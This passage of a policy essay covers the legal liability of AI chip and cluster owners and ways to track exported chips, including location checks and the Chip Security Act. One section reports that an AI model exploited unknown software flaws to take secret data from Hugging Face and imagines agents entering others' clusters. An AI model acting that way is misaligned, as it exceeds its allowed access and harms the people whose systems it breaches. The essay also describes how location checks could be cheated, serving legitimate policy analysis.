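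In a leading Missouri case, a mother telephoned a pawnshop and asked it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. Federal law shields gun dealers from ordinary negligence claims, but the state's highest court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment, as KCUR's *Missouri High Court Allows Claim Against Shop That Sold Gun* (2016) reports. The case is relevant to anyone who sells used servers, because the pawnshop had sold the gun outright and had no control over it afterwards.

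Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The idea goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords held an English mill owner liable when water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people take care. Blasting is the standard example. A defendant may be liable even when someone else's crime caused the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's supreme court held that the companies responsible for the store were liable for the damage.

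### Four owners

A provider faces the greatest risk of liability when it knows what its tenant is planning. Suppose a cloud company's support staff read a customer's messages about disabling hospital equipment, but the company keeps renting chips to the customer because the account is profitable, and patients die. Their families would probably win a lawsuit against the company because it knew of the plan, let the customer use chips it controlled and could have stopped the job.

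Liability depends largely on whether the "landlord" rents out the chips or only the building, because negligent entrustment traditionally covers only movable property. Chips are movable, but a renter never takes them away, so a court would have to accept that remote use counts. The Maine court refused to extend negligent entrustment to houses, so a landlord that let only the building would have a better defence than the cloud company, even if it knew just as much about the misuse. It could still be prosecuted if it meant to help with the crime.

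The cloud company would cite a recent copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had received notices of more than 160,000 instances of apparent infringement by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Music companies argued that its warnings and suspensions were inadequate, and won a billion-dollar verdict. The US Supreme Court reversed the verdict in March 2026, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), because a provider must have intended the infringement, not just known about it. Intent is shown by either encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

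*Cox* does not govern state-law suits over physical injury. Even within copyright, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). But the decision suggests that judges are reluctant to hold the provider of a general service liable for knowing that some customers misbehave. A cloud company would very likely win if it knew only that there were probably a few fraudsters among its thousands of customers, but would probably lose if it knew of a particular customer's plan to hurt people.

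An owner deceived by a shell company will usually escape liability, because it neither knew nor had reason to know who the customer was. This depends on how convincing the deception was. If a military institute used a real software firm with real accounts as its front, ordinary checks would not have exposed it. The owner would be more likely to be liable if its own staff had noticed that the payments came from an unrelated company and approved the account anyway.

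Someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, so owners may worry that voluntary checks will expose them to more claims. The Kansas court's survey of earlier cases is mostly reassuring. Two people who drove a drunk man to his car owed no duty to the person he then injured, because they had agreed only to take him to the car. By the same logic, a provider that offers to check identities has not promised to check what its customers compute. But Kansas courts imposed a duty on engineers hired to inspect a toll road for safety, so an auditor hired by a provider to screen for dangerous customers might have one too.

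Owners of badly protected clusters would probably also win if strangers harmed by an intruder sued them, though that result is harder to defend. Suppose a university protects 500 H100s with one password that dozens of students share, and an intruder uses the chips to extort money from a hospital. The university did not know the intruder and had no relationship with the hospital. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable for a fire that trespassers started and that spread to nearby buildings, because the owner had not known of earlier break-ins and fires there.

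The hospital's lawyers might reply by citing *Wood v. Groh* (2000), a Kansas case in which a gun owner's son opened a locked gun cabinet with a screwdriver and accidentally shot a girl. The state's supreme court allowed a claim of negligent supervision. The later Kansas decision stressed that the shooter was the owner's child and that guns are inherently dangerous, so their owners must take the highest degree of care. The university has no such relationship with the intruder, and few judges would consider a server inherently dangerous in the way a gun is. The hospital would also struggle to recover a ransom, because courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

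The university's position would be much worse if it had already suffered several intrusions and done nothing, or if it had broken a law that required better protection. Many American courts treat a breach of a safety law as proof of negligence when the law was meant to protect people like the victim. The plaintiff in the pawnshop case also made this kind of claim (*Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.*, Missouri Supreme Court, 2016). A security law for clusters could therefore help victims in court even if it did not mention compensation.

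If thieves take the chips and sell them, the owner is very unlikely to be liable for what the buyer does. Courts have disagreed about whether drivers are liable when they leave their keys in a car and a thief crashes it, but the crash usually follows soon after the theft. Stolen chips may pass through several hands before anyone misuses them, perhaps a year later in another country. The victim would also have to prove that the misuse would not have happened without these particular chips, and the buyer could often have rented others. The Alaskan case is also weak support for liability because explosives, unlike chips, can destroy a neighbourhood from inside the store. The owner's main risk is separate liability for helping the thieves or lying about the theft.

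The owners liable under tort law would therefore mostly be those who knew about the planned misuse. Owners who neglect their locks and passwords have good reasons to protect their property and their customers' data, but little legal reason to protect strangers.

### What reasonable security could mean

Lawmakers could change this by imposing a duty of reasonable care on owners of clusters, and they would then have to say what is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if:

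B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Consider a company with 1,000 H100s that could spend $200,000 a year on better login security and monitoring. If this lowered the yearly chance of a serious intrusion from 3 to 1 percent, and an intruder would do $20 million of harm, P × L would be $400,000, so the company should spend the money. For a laboratory with 16 H100s, protection might cost $50,000 and the likely harm might be $1 million. With the same reduction in risk, P × L would be $20,000, and the laboratory could reasonably choose something cheaper. In practice nobody knows P or L precisely, so a written standard would help both owners and judges.

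The most detailed standard came from the former Data Center Validated End User scheme for pre-approved foreign data centres. BIS set these conditions in January 2025:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Buildings | No windows in the core server areas, and either guards on patrol at all hours or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vetting of everyone with access, no unescorted access for people on US sanctions lists or with a history of working for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, and a programme against insider threats |
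| Accounts and systems | Records of usage, and cloud security at the US government's "FedRAMP High" level, certified every year by an outside assessor |
| Chips on site | Means of detecting tampering, procedures to prevent seizure, and a count for each site every February and August that included chips lost, broken, moved or resold |
| Transport and disposal | Vetted shippers, a record of custody, an inventory on arrival and verifiable disposal |
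| Incidents and records | Reports of theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days, and records kept for five years and open to BIS |

The scheme also sensibly covered chips whose owner did not run them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the owner and the operator would each have needed approval, so neither could leave security to the other.

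One of BIS's conditions went well beyond security and made data centres "responsible for ensuring" that nobody used the chips for certain purposes, including military support for restricted countries, censorship and unlawful surveillance. This came close to making an owner responsible for its customers' conduct, no matter how careful the owner had been. An owner that broke the condition could lose its approved status, be refused chips or export licences, and face any other penalty US law allowed.

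The security measures were due from 15 January 2026, but BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule that contained them and abolished the scheme in November. The conditions therefore apply to nobody now, and there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

The conditions are still a useful model for large clusters. Together they cover thieves, intruders, dishonest employees and an owner that secretly sells its own chips, and the twice-yearly counts would help even if the alarms failed. But the 30-day limit for reporting a theft is much too long, since the chips could be abroad within a few days. The conditions would also be far too expensive for a university department with two servers. It would do better with a locked room, a separate account for each user, a second login step, prompt removal of people who leave, and a list of serial numbers that someone checks every few months. If chips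 go missing or a stranger gains access, the department should tell the police and the supplier immediately.

### Guns, explosives and nuclear material

Governments already assign duties to people who hold other dangerous things, and some of those duties would suit chips.

| | Firearm storage laws in some US states | US explosives licences | Nuclear material accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Gun owners, often only those with children around | Anyone who makes, sells or acquires commercial explosives | Governments, which pass it on to the operators of nuclear plants |
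| Approval beforehand | Usually none for storage | Federal licence or permit, with background checks | National licence |
| Main duty | Keep guns locked up or out of children's reach | Use approved locked stores, inspect them at least every seven days and keep records | Measure the material, record every movement and admit inspectors |
| Reporting a loss | Required in some states | Within 24 hours of discovery | Without delay |

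The evidence is best for firearms. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reviewed the studies and found good evidence that laws meant to keep guns away from children reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people. There is much less evidence about crimes with stolen guns. The results for children may also not carry over to chips, because a lock that stops an impulsive teenager may not stop a professional thief.

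The effect of explosives licences is hard to measure. Bomb-makers can use other materials, so the number of bombings does not show whether licences stop them getting commercial explosives. But weekly inspections and a 24-hour reporting limit at least let the police learn of a theft while they still have a chance of recovering the explosives.

Nuclear accounting works by subtraction. The amount missing is:

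missing = opening stock + received − sent out − closing stock

At a nuclear plant, the recorded and measured amounts of material rarely match exactly, because some material sticks to pipes, ends up in waste or is hard to measure. By 2003, after about 25 years of operation, the accounts of Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant were about 200 kilograms of plutonium short. Chips are much easier to account for because they can be counted. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends out 350, it should have 11,650. If auditors find only 11,610, the owner has to explain what happened to the missing 40, which is enough to fill five H100 servers.

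Comparing records with measurements can expose a false declaration, as it did in 1992 when IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium did not match their analysis of samples. But before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the sites it had declared. Similarly, accounting can show whether an owner still has the chips it declared, but it cannot reveal chips that nobody declared.

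Explosives rules are probably the best model for medium-sized clusters, because they require regular checks and quick reports without international inspectors. Full accounting makes more sense for the largest data centres, which already track their equipment for tax and maintenance. Small owners could reasonably have only a simple storage duty. But all three regimes concern things that are dangerous in themselves, while most chips are used for harmless work such as serving adverts, which is a good reason to be more lenient with their owners.

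### Strict liability, insurance and safe harbours

Some legal scholars think that even good security rules would leave AI companies too little reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In a negligence case over a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a developer that had done the usual tests would probably escape liability for negligence if a criminal got around the model's safeguards, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm, so it might wait to release the model until the safeguards were better.

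Weil accepts that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe bigger than its assets and insurance. He proposes punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) for near misses, cases in which a modest harm showed that the system could have caused a disaster. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, courts could charge the company for a risk of up to $10 trillion by awarding the maximum each time. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. The approach therefore depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, and on courts being able to estimate the size of disasters that did not happen.

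Weil's argument is about developers, so it covers a hardware owner that trains a frontier model on its own chips. It is much weaker for an owner that rents them out, because renting out computing power is a common business and most customers harm nobody. Judge Richard Posner reasoned in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a chemical spill, that there is little need for strict liability when ordinary care would have prevented the accident. Likewise, good security and customer checks would prevent much misuse.

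Weil's comparison with guns also counts against strict liability for chip owners. In 2005 Congress largely protected gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil sees a reasonable distinction between guns and AI, because developers can build safeguards into a model, but nobody can make a gun that works for home defence and not for murder. Today's chips are more like guns in this respect, since an H100 multiplies numbers the same way for a hospital as for a blackmailer.

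Supporters of wider strict liability would make the supplier of a dangerous product pay only the damages that the culprit could not. The supplier would then have good reason to know its customers and to insure against harm they cause to others. Supporters also argue that negligence law can discourage companies from looking for risks, because a plaintiff may later use the records against them. Export law deals with that problem by penalising companies that avoid finding out.

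Opponents reply that a supplier cannot easily prevent deliberate harm, because the criminal can change plans once the supplier has acted. They add that deliberate harm has no natural upper limit, and that if suppliers had to cover it, Boeing would have had to pay for the attacks of 11 September 2001. These objections are weaker against a cloud company than against a seller of chips, because a cloud company can change its precautions during the rental.

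Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims received something, as it does with cars. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect clusters and charge careless owners more. But the insurance would be hard to price because insurers have little experience of large losses from misused chips. Weil notes that regulators would also have to estimate the maximum harm to decide how much cover to require. Even then, insurance might not be enough. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no AI company could pay.

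Friedman would therefore make frontier AI companies jointly pay any damages the responsible company could not. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Companies would then want to monitor each other and might set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. But companies might also take more risks if others share the bill, so Friedman would normally make the others pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Similarly, American nuclear reactor owners must contribute if an accident at any one reactor costs more than its insurance covers.

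A handful of large cloud companies could probably supervise each other in this way, unlike thousands of small owners, but they would learn a lot about their competitors. Friedman also acknowledges that sharing liability does little if courts rarely find anyone liable, which is likely to be the case for chip owners.

A safe harbour works in the opposite direction, by protecting companies that meet a set standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain suits if its security programme follows a recognised framework, such as FedRAMP's. The law concerns stolen personal information, so it would not help an owner whose chips were used against strangers, but a legislature could easily write a similar one for clusters.

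Companies like safe harbours because they can know in advance what they have to do. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related proposal on California's SB 1047 that developers should share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice and contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so best practice may be inadequate.

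That objection is weaker for hardware owners. Guards, login security and stock checks are well understood, and an owner can do little about the parts of AI safety that are less well understood. A safe harbour with a standard that officials revised every year or two would be a fair exchange for a duty to protect strangers. The safe harbour should not cover an owner that knew what a customer was planning.

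### When the third party is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, and it can do things that nobody asked for. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had exploited unknown software flaws to obtain secret information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under current law an agent is not a person, so nobody can sue it. The company that runs it cannot rely on the rule that people need not control third parties, because legally the agent is the company's own tool.

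Responsibility therefore depends on who runs the agent. An owner that runs one on its own chips must take reasonable care, as it would with any other machine. If a customer runs the agent on rented chips, the customer is primarily responsible, and the provider is in the same position as with a human tenant. The provider would probably be liable only if it learned that the agent was causing physical harm and left it running. An agent might also get into another owner's cluster and use it. That owner would be a victim, like the university with the shared password, until it noticed the agent and failed to shut it down.

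A proposal that circulated online in 2026 would make anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, just as a company can already be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf. If the crime required intent, the court would consider whether the AI intended the act, even if nobody at the company did. The aim is to make companies invest in preventing harm instead of in paperwork showing they were not to blame.

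Critics thought the criminal part went too far. A farmer whose cattle stray has to pay for the neighbour's crops but is not guilty of trespass. A jury might also refuse to believe that software can intend anything, and companies could set up subsidiaries to take the blame. Some preferred ordinary negligence, while others wanted strict liability for the most dangerous uses only, which would avoid the question of intent. The compensation part is easier to defend because the company that deploys an agent chooses the model and its permissions, which a victim cannot do.

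One critic worried that the proposal would make companies liable for whatever ran on their hardware, but a clear definition of "deploy" can prevent this. A customer who rents chips from Google and installs a freely available model is deploying it, while Google only supplies the machine. But if a cloud company offers customers a ready-made model, the company is deploying it and would be liable for what the model did, even if it would not be liable for the same act by a customer who had only rented the chips.

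## Can chips be tracked after they are sold?

A company that rents out chips can see that they are still in its racks, but once chips are sold, usually neither the seller nor the government that licensed the sale can tell where they are. Tracking a chip requires a record of where it should be and a way to check that it is there. Paperwork can provide the record, and inspectors, cameras, couriers or electronic signals can do the checking, although none of these checks works well on a chip lying in a crate.

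Avellar and Grunewald rate six methods on the scale they use for customer checks:

| Method | What it can show | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | A seller sent the chip to the declared buyer | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | The chip is in the building that day | High | High |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment has stayed in view | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation |
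| Video walkthrough | Staff can show the chip when asked | Medium | Moderate |
| Return request | The owner can still get hold of the chip | High | Moderate |
| Delay-based location verification | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | High | Low |

### Registries and shipping documents

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS already has licence applications and export filings, but these show only the total a company has received over the years, not what it still has. Its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs either. Tim Fist and Grunewald recommended a registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to use one as the common reference for every other check.

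A registry by itself shows only what people have reported. If a Malaysian company sells a server to a buyer in Jakarta and tells nobody, the entry will be wrong until an inspector asks to see the server. The company will then have to explain where it went, which gives registered owners a good reason to report sales. The registry would also need reports from foreign resellers, and some of their governments may not cooperate.

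Responsibility becomes unclear when a chip is resold several times. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

Auditors can test such records cheaply against shipping documents. They pick some chips at random and check that the names, quantities and destinations agree across the export licence, purchase order, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. But smugglers can forge documents, and following every resale abroad would be impractical. The method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

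### Inspections, cameras and return requests

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with the records. This takes a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would save visits for risky exports. The inspector should also switch the machine on and verify the chip's identity cryptographically, because labels are not enough, as the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro plot showed. Even without a registry, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the thousands of chips its owner has bought.

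Inspectors can uncover large-scale diversion by checking a random sample of chips. If an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them, inspectors who check 22 at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. For the same chance, they must check about 230 if 100 chips are missing, and about a quarter of all the chips if only one server with eight chips is missing.

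Cameras let inspectors check equipment without travelling to it. IAEA inspectors use cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that one records anyone who interferes with the other. Where fixed cameras are impractical, staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them which rack to open.

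The main weakness of video is that AI can now generate convincing live footage of a data centre. Auditors can make such fakes harder to produce by controlling the encrypted video link and giving unexpected instructions, such as to hold up a code they have just sent. Each camera should also have a built-in certificate that identifies it. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera with such certificates, but could not confirm that it also stamped its footage with the time and place.

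Alternatively, BIS could name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff there would check the chip and return it. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. A few inspection requests would add little to this work, especially if BIS lent replacements. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

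Returning a chip on request shows that the owner can get it back quickly, but not that it never left. A smuggler still in touch with a buyer in Shenzhen could have a chip flown to Singapore within a day. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive, and the buyer would keep losing chips it was using. Avellar and Grunewald would discourage it further by requiring an established courier, whose records show where a parcel started. They rate the method "high", but CSET considers electronic checks more robust than mailing chips in or inspecting them by video.

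### Measuring distance with the speed of light

The electronic check that CSET has in mind is delay-based location verification, often called ping-based verification. It depends on attestation, a chip's ability to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
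2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this chip answered and that it did not prepare the answer in advance.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come.

The calculation uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light:

maximum distance = c × t / 2

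Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and t is the time between question and answer. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, light could have covered 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*), which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious regulator would still use 1,500, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

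The chip is normally much closer than the distance limit, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. These delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

A landmark in Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that responds to it in 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it might be in Shenzhen or still in Singapore. Showing that a chip in Hanoi is outside China is harder, because the city is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The chip would have to respond to a landmark in Hanoi in less than about a millisecond to rule out China. Regulators would therefore need many landmarks near risky borders, ideally in the same cities as the data centres.

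Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher yearly figure is roughly the price of 400 H100s, which is very little for Nvidia. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

An owner can always slow its replies down, but the chip would then fail the check and attract attention. Cheating to pass is more difficult. No trick could get an answer from Shenzhen to Singapore in 10 milliseconds, but a regulator might have to allow more time because honest replies vary with network traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how far away a cheat could hide:

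hidden distance = speed in fibre × (T − fastest honest reply) / 2

Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the slowest reply the regulator accepts lets a cheating owner move the chips about 100 kilometres. If honest replies from an approved site take between 4 and 14 milliseconds and the regulator accepts them all, the owner could move the chips up to 1,000 kilometres away and connect them to the site by a private fibre line. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile network, the gap was about 39 milliseconds, which would allow a move of nearly 4,000 kilometres. A faster type of 5G connection cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds.

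Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also put the key in another computer next to the landmark, and someone who took over a landmark could report false times. Both attacks take more skill than forging a label. CSET wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, so that the check doesn't rely on the word of the chip's owner or designer.

### From prototype to Nvidia's software

Researchers have already built a rudimentary version of the delay check for the H100. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware, May 2025), citing Reuters, reported that Google's parent company was using something similar to protect its own AI chips against theft. The check is easiest for an owner with good records of its own sites, because it has no reason to fake its chips' locations.

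In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. The program on the customer's machine is open source, and it reports on power use, errors and how busy the chips are. It can also estimate the chips' location from network delays, and Nvidia told Reuters that it could identify which country they were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). By May 2026 the software was generally available as Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia was using attestation to check the chips' integrity.

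At first the tracking software helped honest owners much more than it helped regulators. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who installs it can also disable or remove it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software. By then, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips.

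On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. US officials could use the data in audits, and Nvidia would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A developer might now use about that many to train a single frontier model, so most of the world's AI chips were still not covered.

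Nvidia's requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, which could drop it as easily as it introduced it. The requirement also does little to restrain a company that no longer needs Nvidia's support. The obvious penalty is to stop supplying the company, which would not deter a smuggler who has already sold the chips.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can sign a reply only if it has power and a network connection, so the delay check cannot detect diversion on the way to the data centre, while the chip is on a ship, in a warehouse or in an uninstalled server. US officials have tried to fill this gap by hiding physical trackers in the packaging of some shipments, and sometimes inside servers from Dell and Super Micro, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). The trackers help investigators follow shipments they already suspect,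 but a smuggler who finds one can throw it away.

A chip may also fail to reply for innocent reasons, since chips break and some owners keep sensitive systems off the internet. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, an owner of 10,000 chips would take about 45 out of service each year. A missing reply is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the regulator can only know that a reply is missing if it has a registry. This is why CSET would combine the checks with inspections. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

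Location data cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company bought a Malaysian tenant that rents 1,000 H100s, location checks would still show the chips in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald treat finding out who uses a chip, and for what, as separate tasks.

### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on or limit its use. Several are meant to make smuggled chips much less attractive by causing them to stop working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative.

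Offline licensing would use signed files like those a commenter suggested in 2023 as an alternative to a regulator's signal. An expiry date would be simple, but an offline chip has no trustworthy clock, so its owner could set the time back. A limit on the number of operations would avoid this problem. An H100 running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a licence for that amount would last a month at that speed, or longer if the chip was less busy, before the owner needed a new one.

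The chip would have to count its own operations in a way that the owner could not alter. There are three main designs:

- The engineer James Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks licences and can switch off essential circuits. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but each would be physically exposed.
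- FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would watch every instruction and all data going in and out, and could enforce more detailed rules than a simple limit. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would have beaten the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
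- The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. Chip companies could adapt these most cheaply, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the firmware can reach them. They are the weakest choice against an owner who wants to cheat.

The taxonomy classes on-chip counting as requiring research and development because it has no working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, followed by four more years before enough chips had it. If work had started in December 2026, the technology would become widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, the taxonomy favours adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, followed by guarantee processors for situations with less trust.

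Rajaraman and colleagues propose a design that lets chips run only at approved locations. Each chip has a small 5G radio in the same package, and an independent mobile operator runs a base station at each approved site. Each time the chip passes a delay check, it receives a short lease to keep computing. If it moves away or loses the radio signal, the lease expires and the chip stops, so a smuggler would gain nothing by keeping it from communicating.

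An earlier design would have permanently erased a chip's key after a failed check. About one check in a thousand on a compliant chip fails by chance, so a chip checked every hour would lose its key after about six weeks on average. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore chose leases, under which a chip would pause after a failed check until it passed another, and the regulator would investigate only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. They tested this in simulation with one device per base station, and no existing GPU has the radio this requires.

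### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering a requirement for location checks that would use methods already available. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, he proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The revised version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips and servers that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would cover data-centre products but not consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors or chips inside the United States.

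The duty would apply to whoever sells the chips, including both Nvidia and a Frankfurt company that resold old servers to Dubai. A manufacturer such as TSMC would have no such duty for chips that other companies designed. The rule would probably not cover chips that a foreign owner had bought before it took effect until someone transferred them. The amendment leaves the Commerce Department to decide who would have to do what.

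Commerce could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements, which the amendment calls attestations, from an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server
- anything else that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination

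An American company could vouch for its chips only if it kept them under continuous, secure control, including during repair and disposal. Microsoft might therefore be able to certify its data centre in Malaysia, while a local competitor would need the US Commerce Department's approval to do the same. The department could vary its requirements by region and company.

Owners could face further demands for information. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require details from anyone involved in selling, distributing, guarding or overseeing the chips, which could well include a data-centre operator. A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry the same penalties.

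The timetable would start on the day the Act became law. The last column assumes, for illustration, that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Step | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | 31 December 2027 |
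| Two years, then yearly for three years | Commerce reports on possible improvements | 31 December 2028 for the first report |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Commerce may require the improvements | As late as 31 December 2030 after the first assessment |

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed to put it in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed very little and that leaders might release the whole package within days. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have done every year for half a century.

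### Is it worth doing?

The sponsors argue that location checks would make smuggling harder. Their June amendment also offers chip buyers a possible benefit, as it would require Commerce to consider whether to relax export controls for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. For an honest data centre in Malaysia, which now usually needs a licence for new chips, looser controls could far outweigh the burden of responding to location checks. The checks might also help owners recover stolen chips, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested in 2024.

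Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

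Nvidia's announcement in November makes it very hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The objection that it is untested is stronger, because no regulator has yet run a system covering a million chips whose owners have good reason to cheat. Infobae reports that Nvidia also says the diversion found by authorities is tiny compared with the computing power China already has. Tracking would bring little benefit if total diversion were that small, but the amount investigators have found is weak evidence of how much they have missed.

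Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues instead that the Act is too weak. Rehman, who reports having no legal experience, examined the version the committee approved in March. That version allows "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back or move incriminating ones out. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

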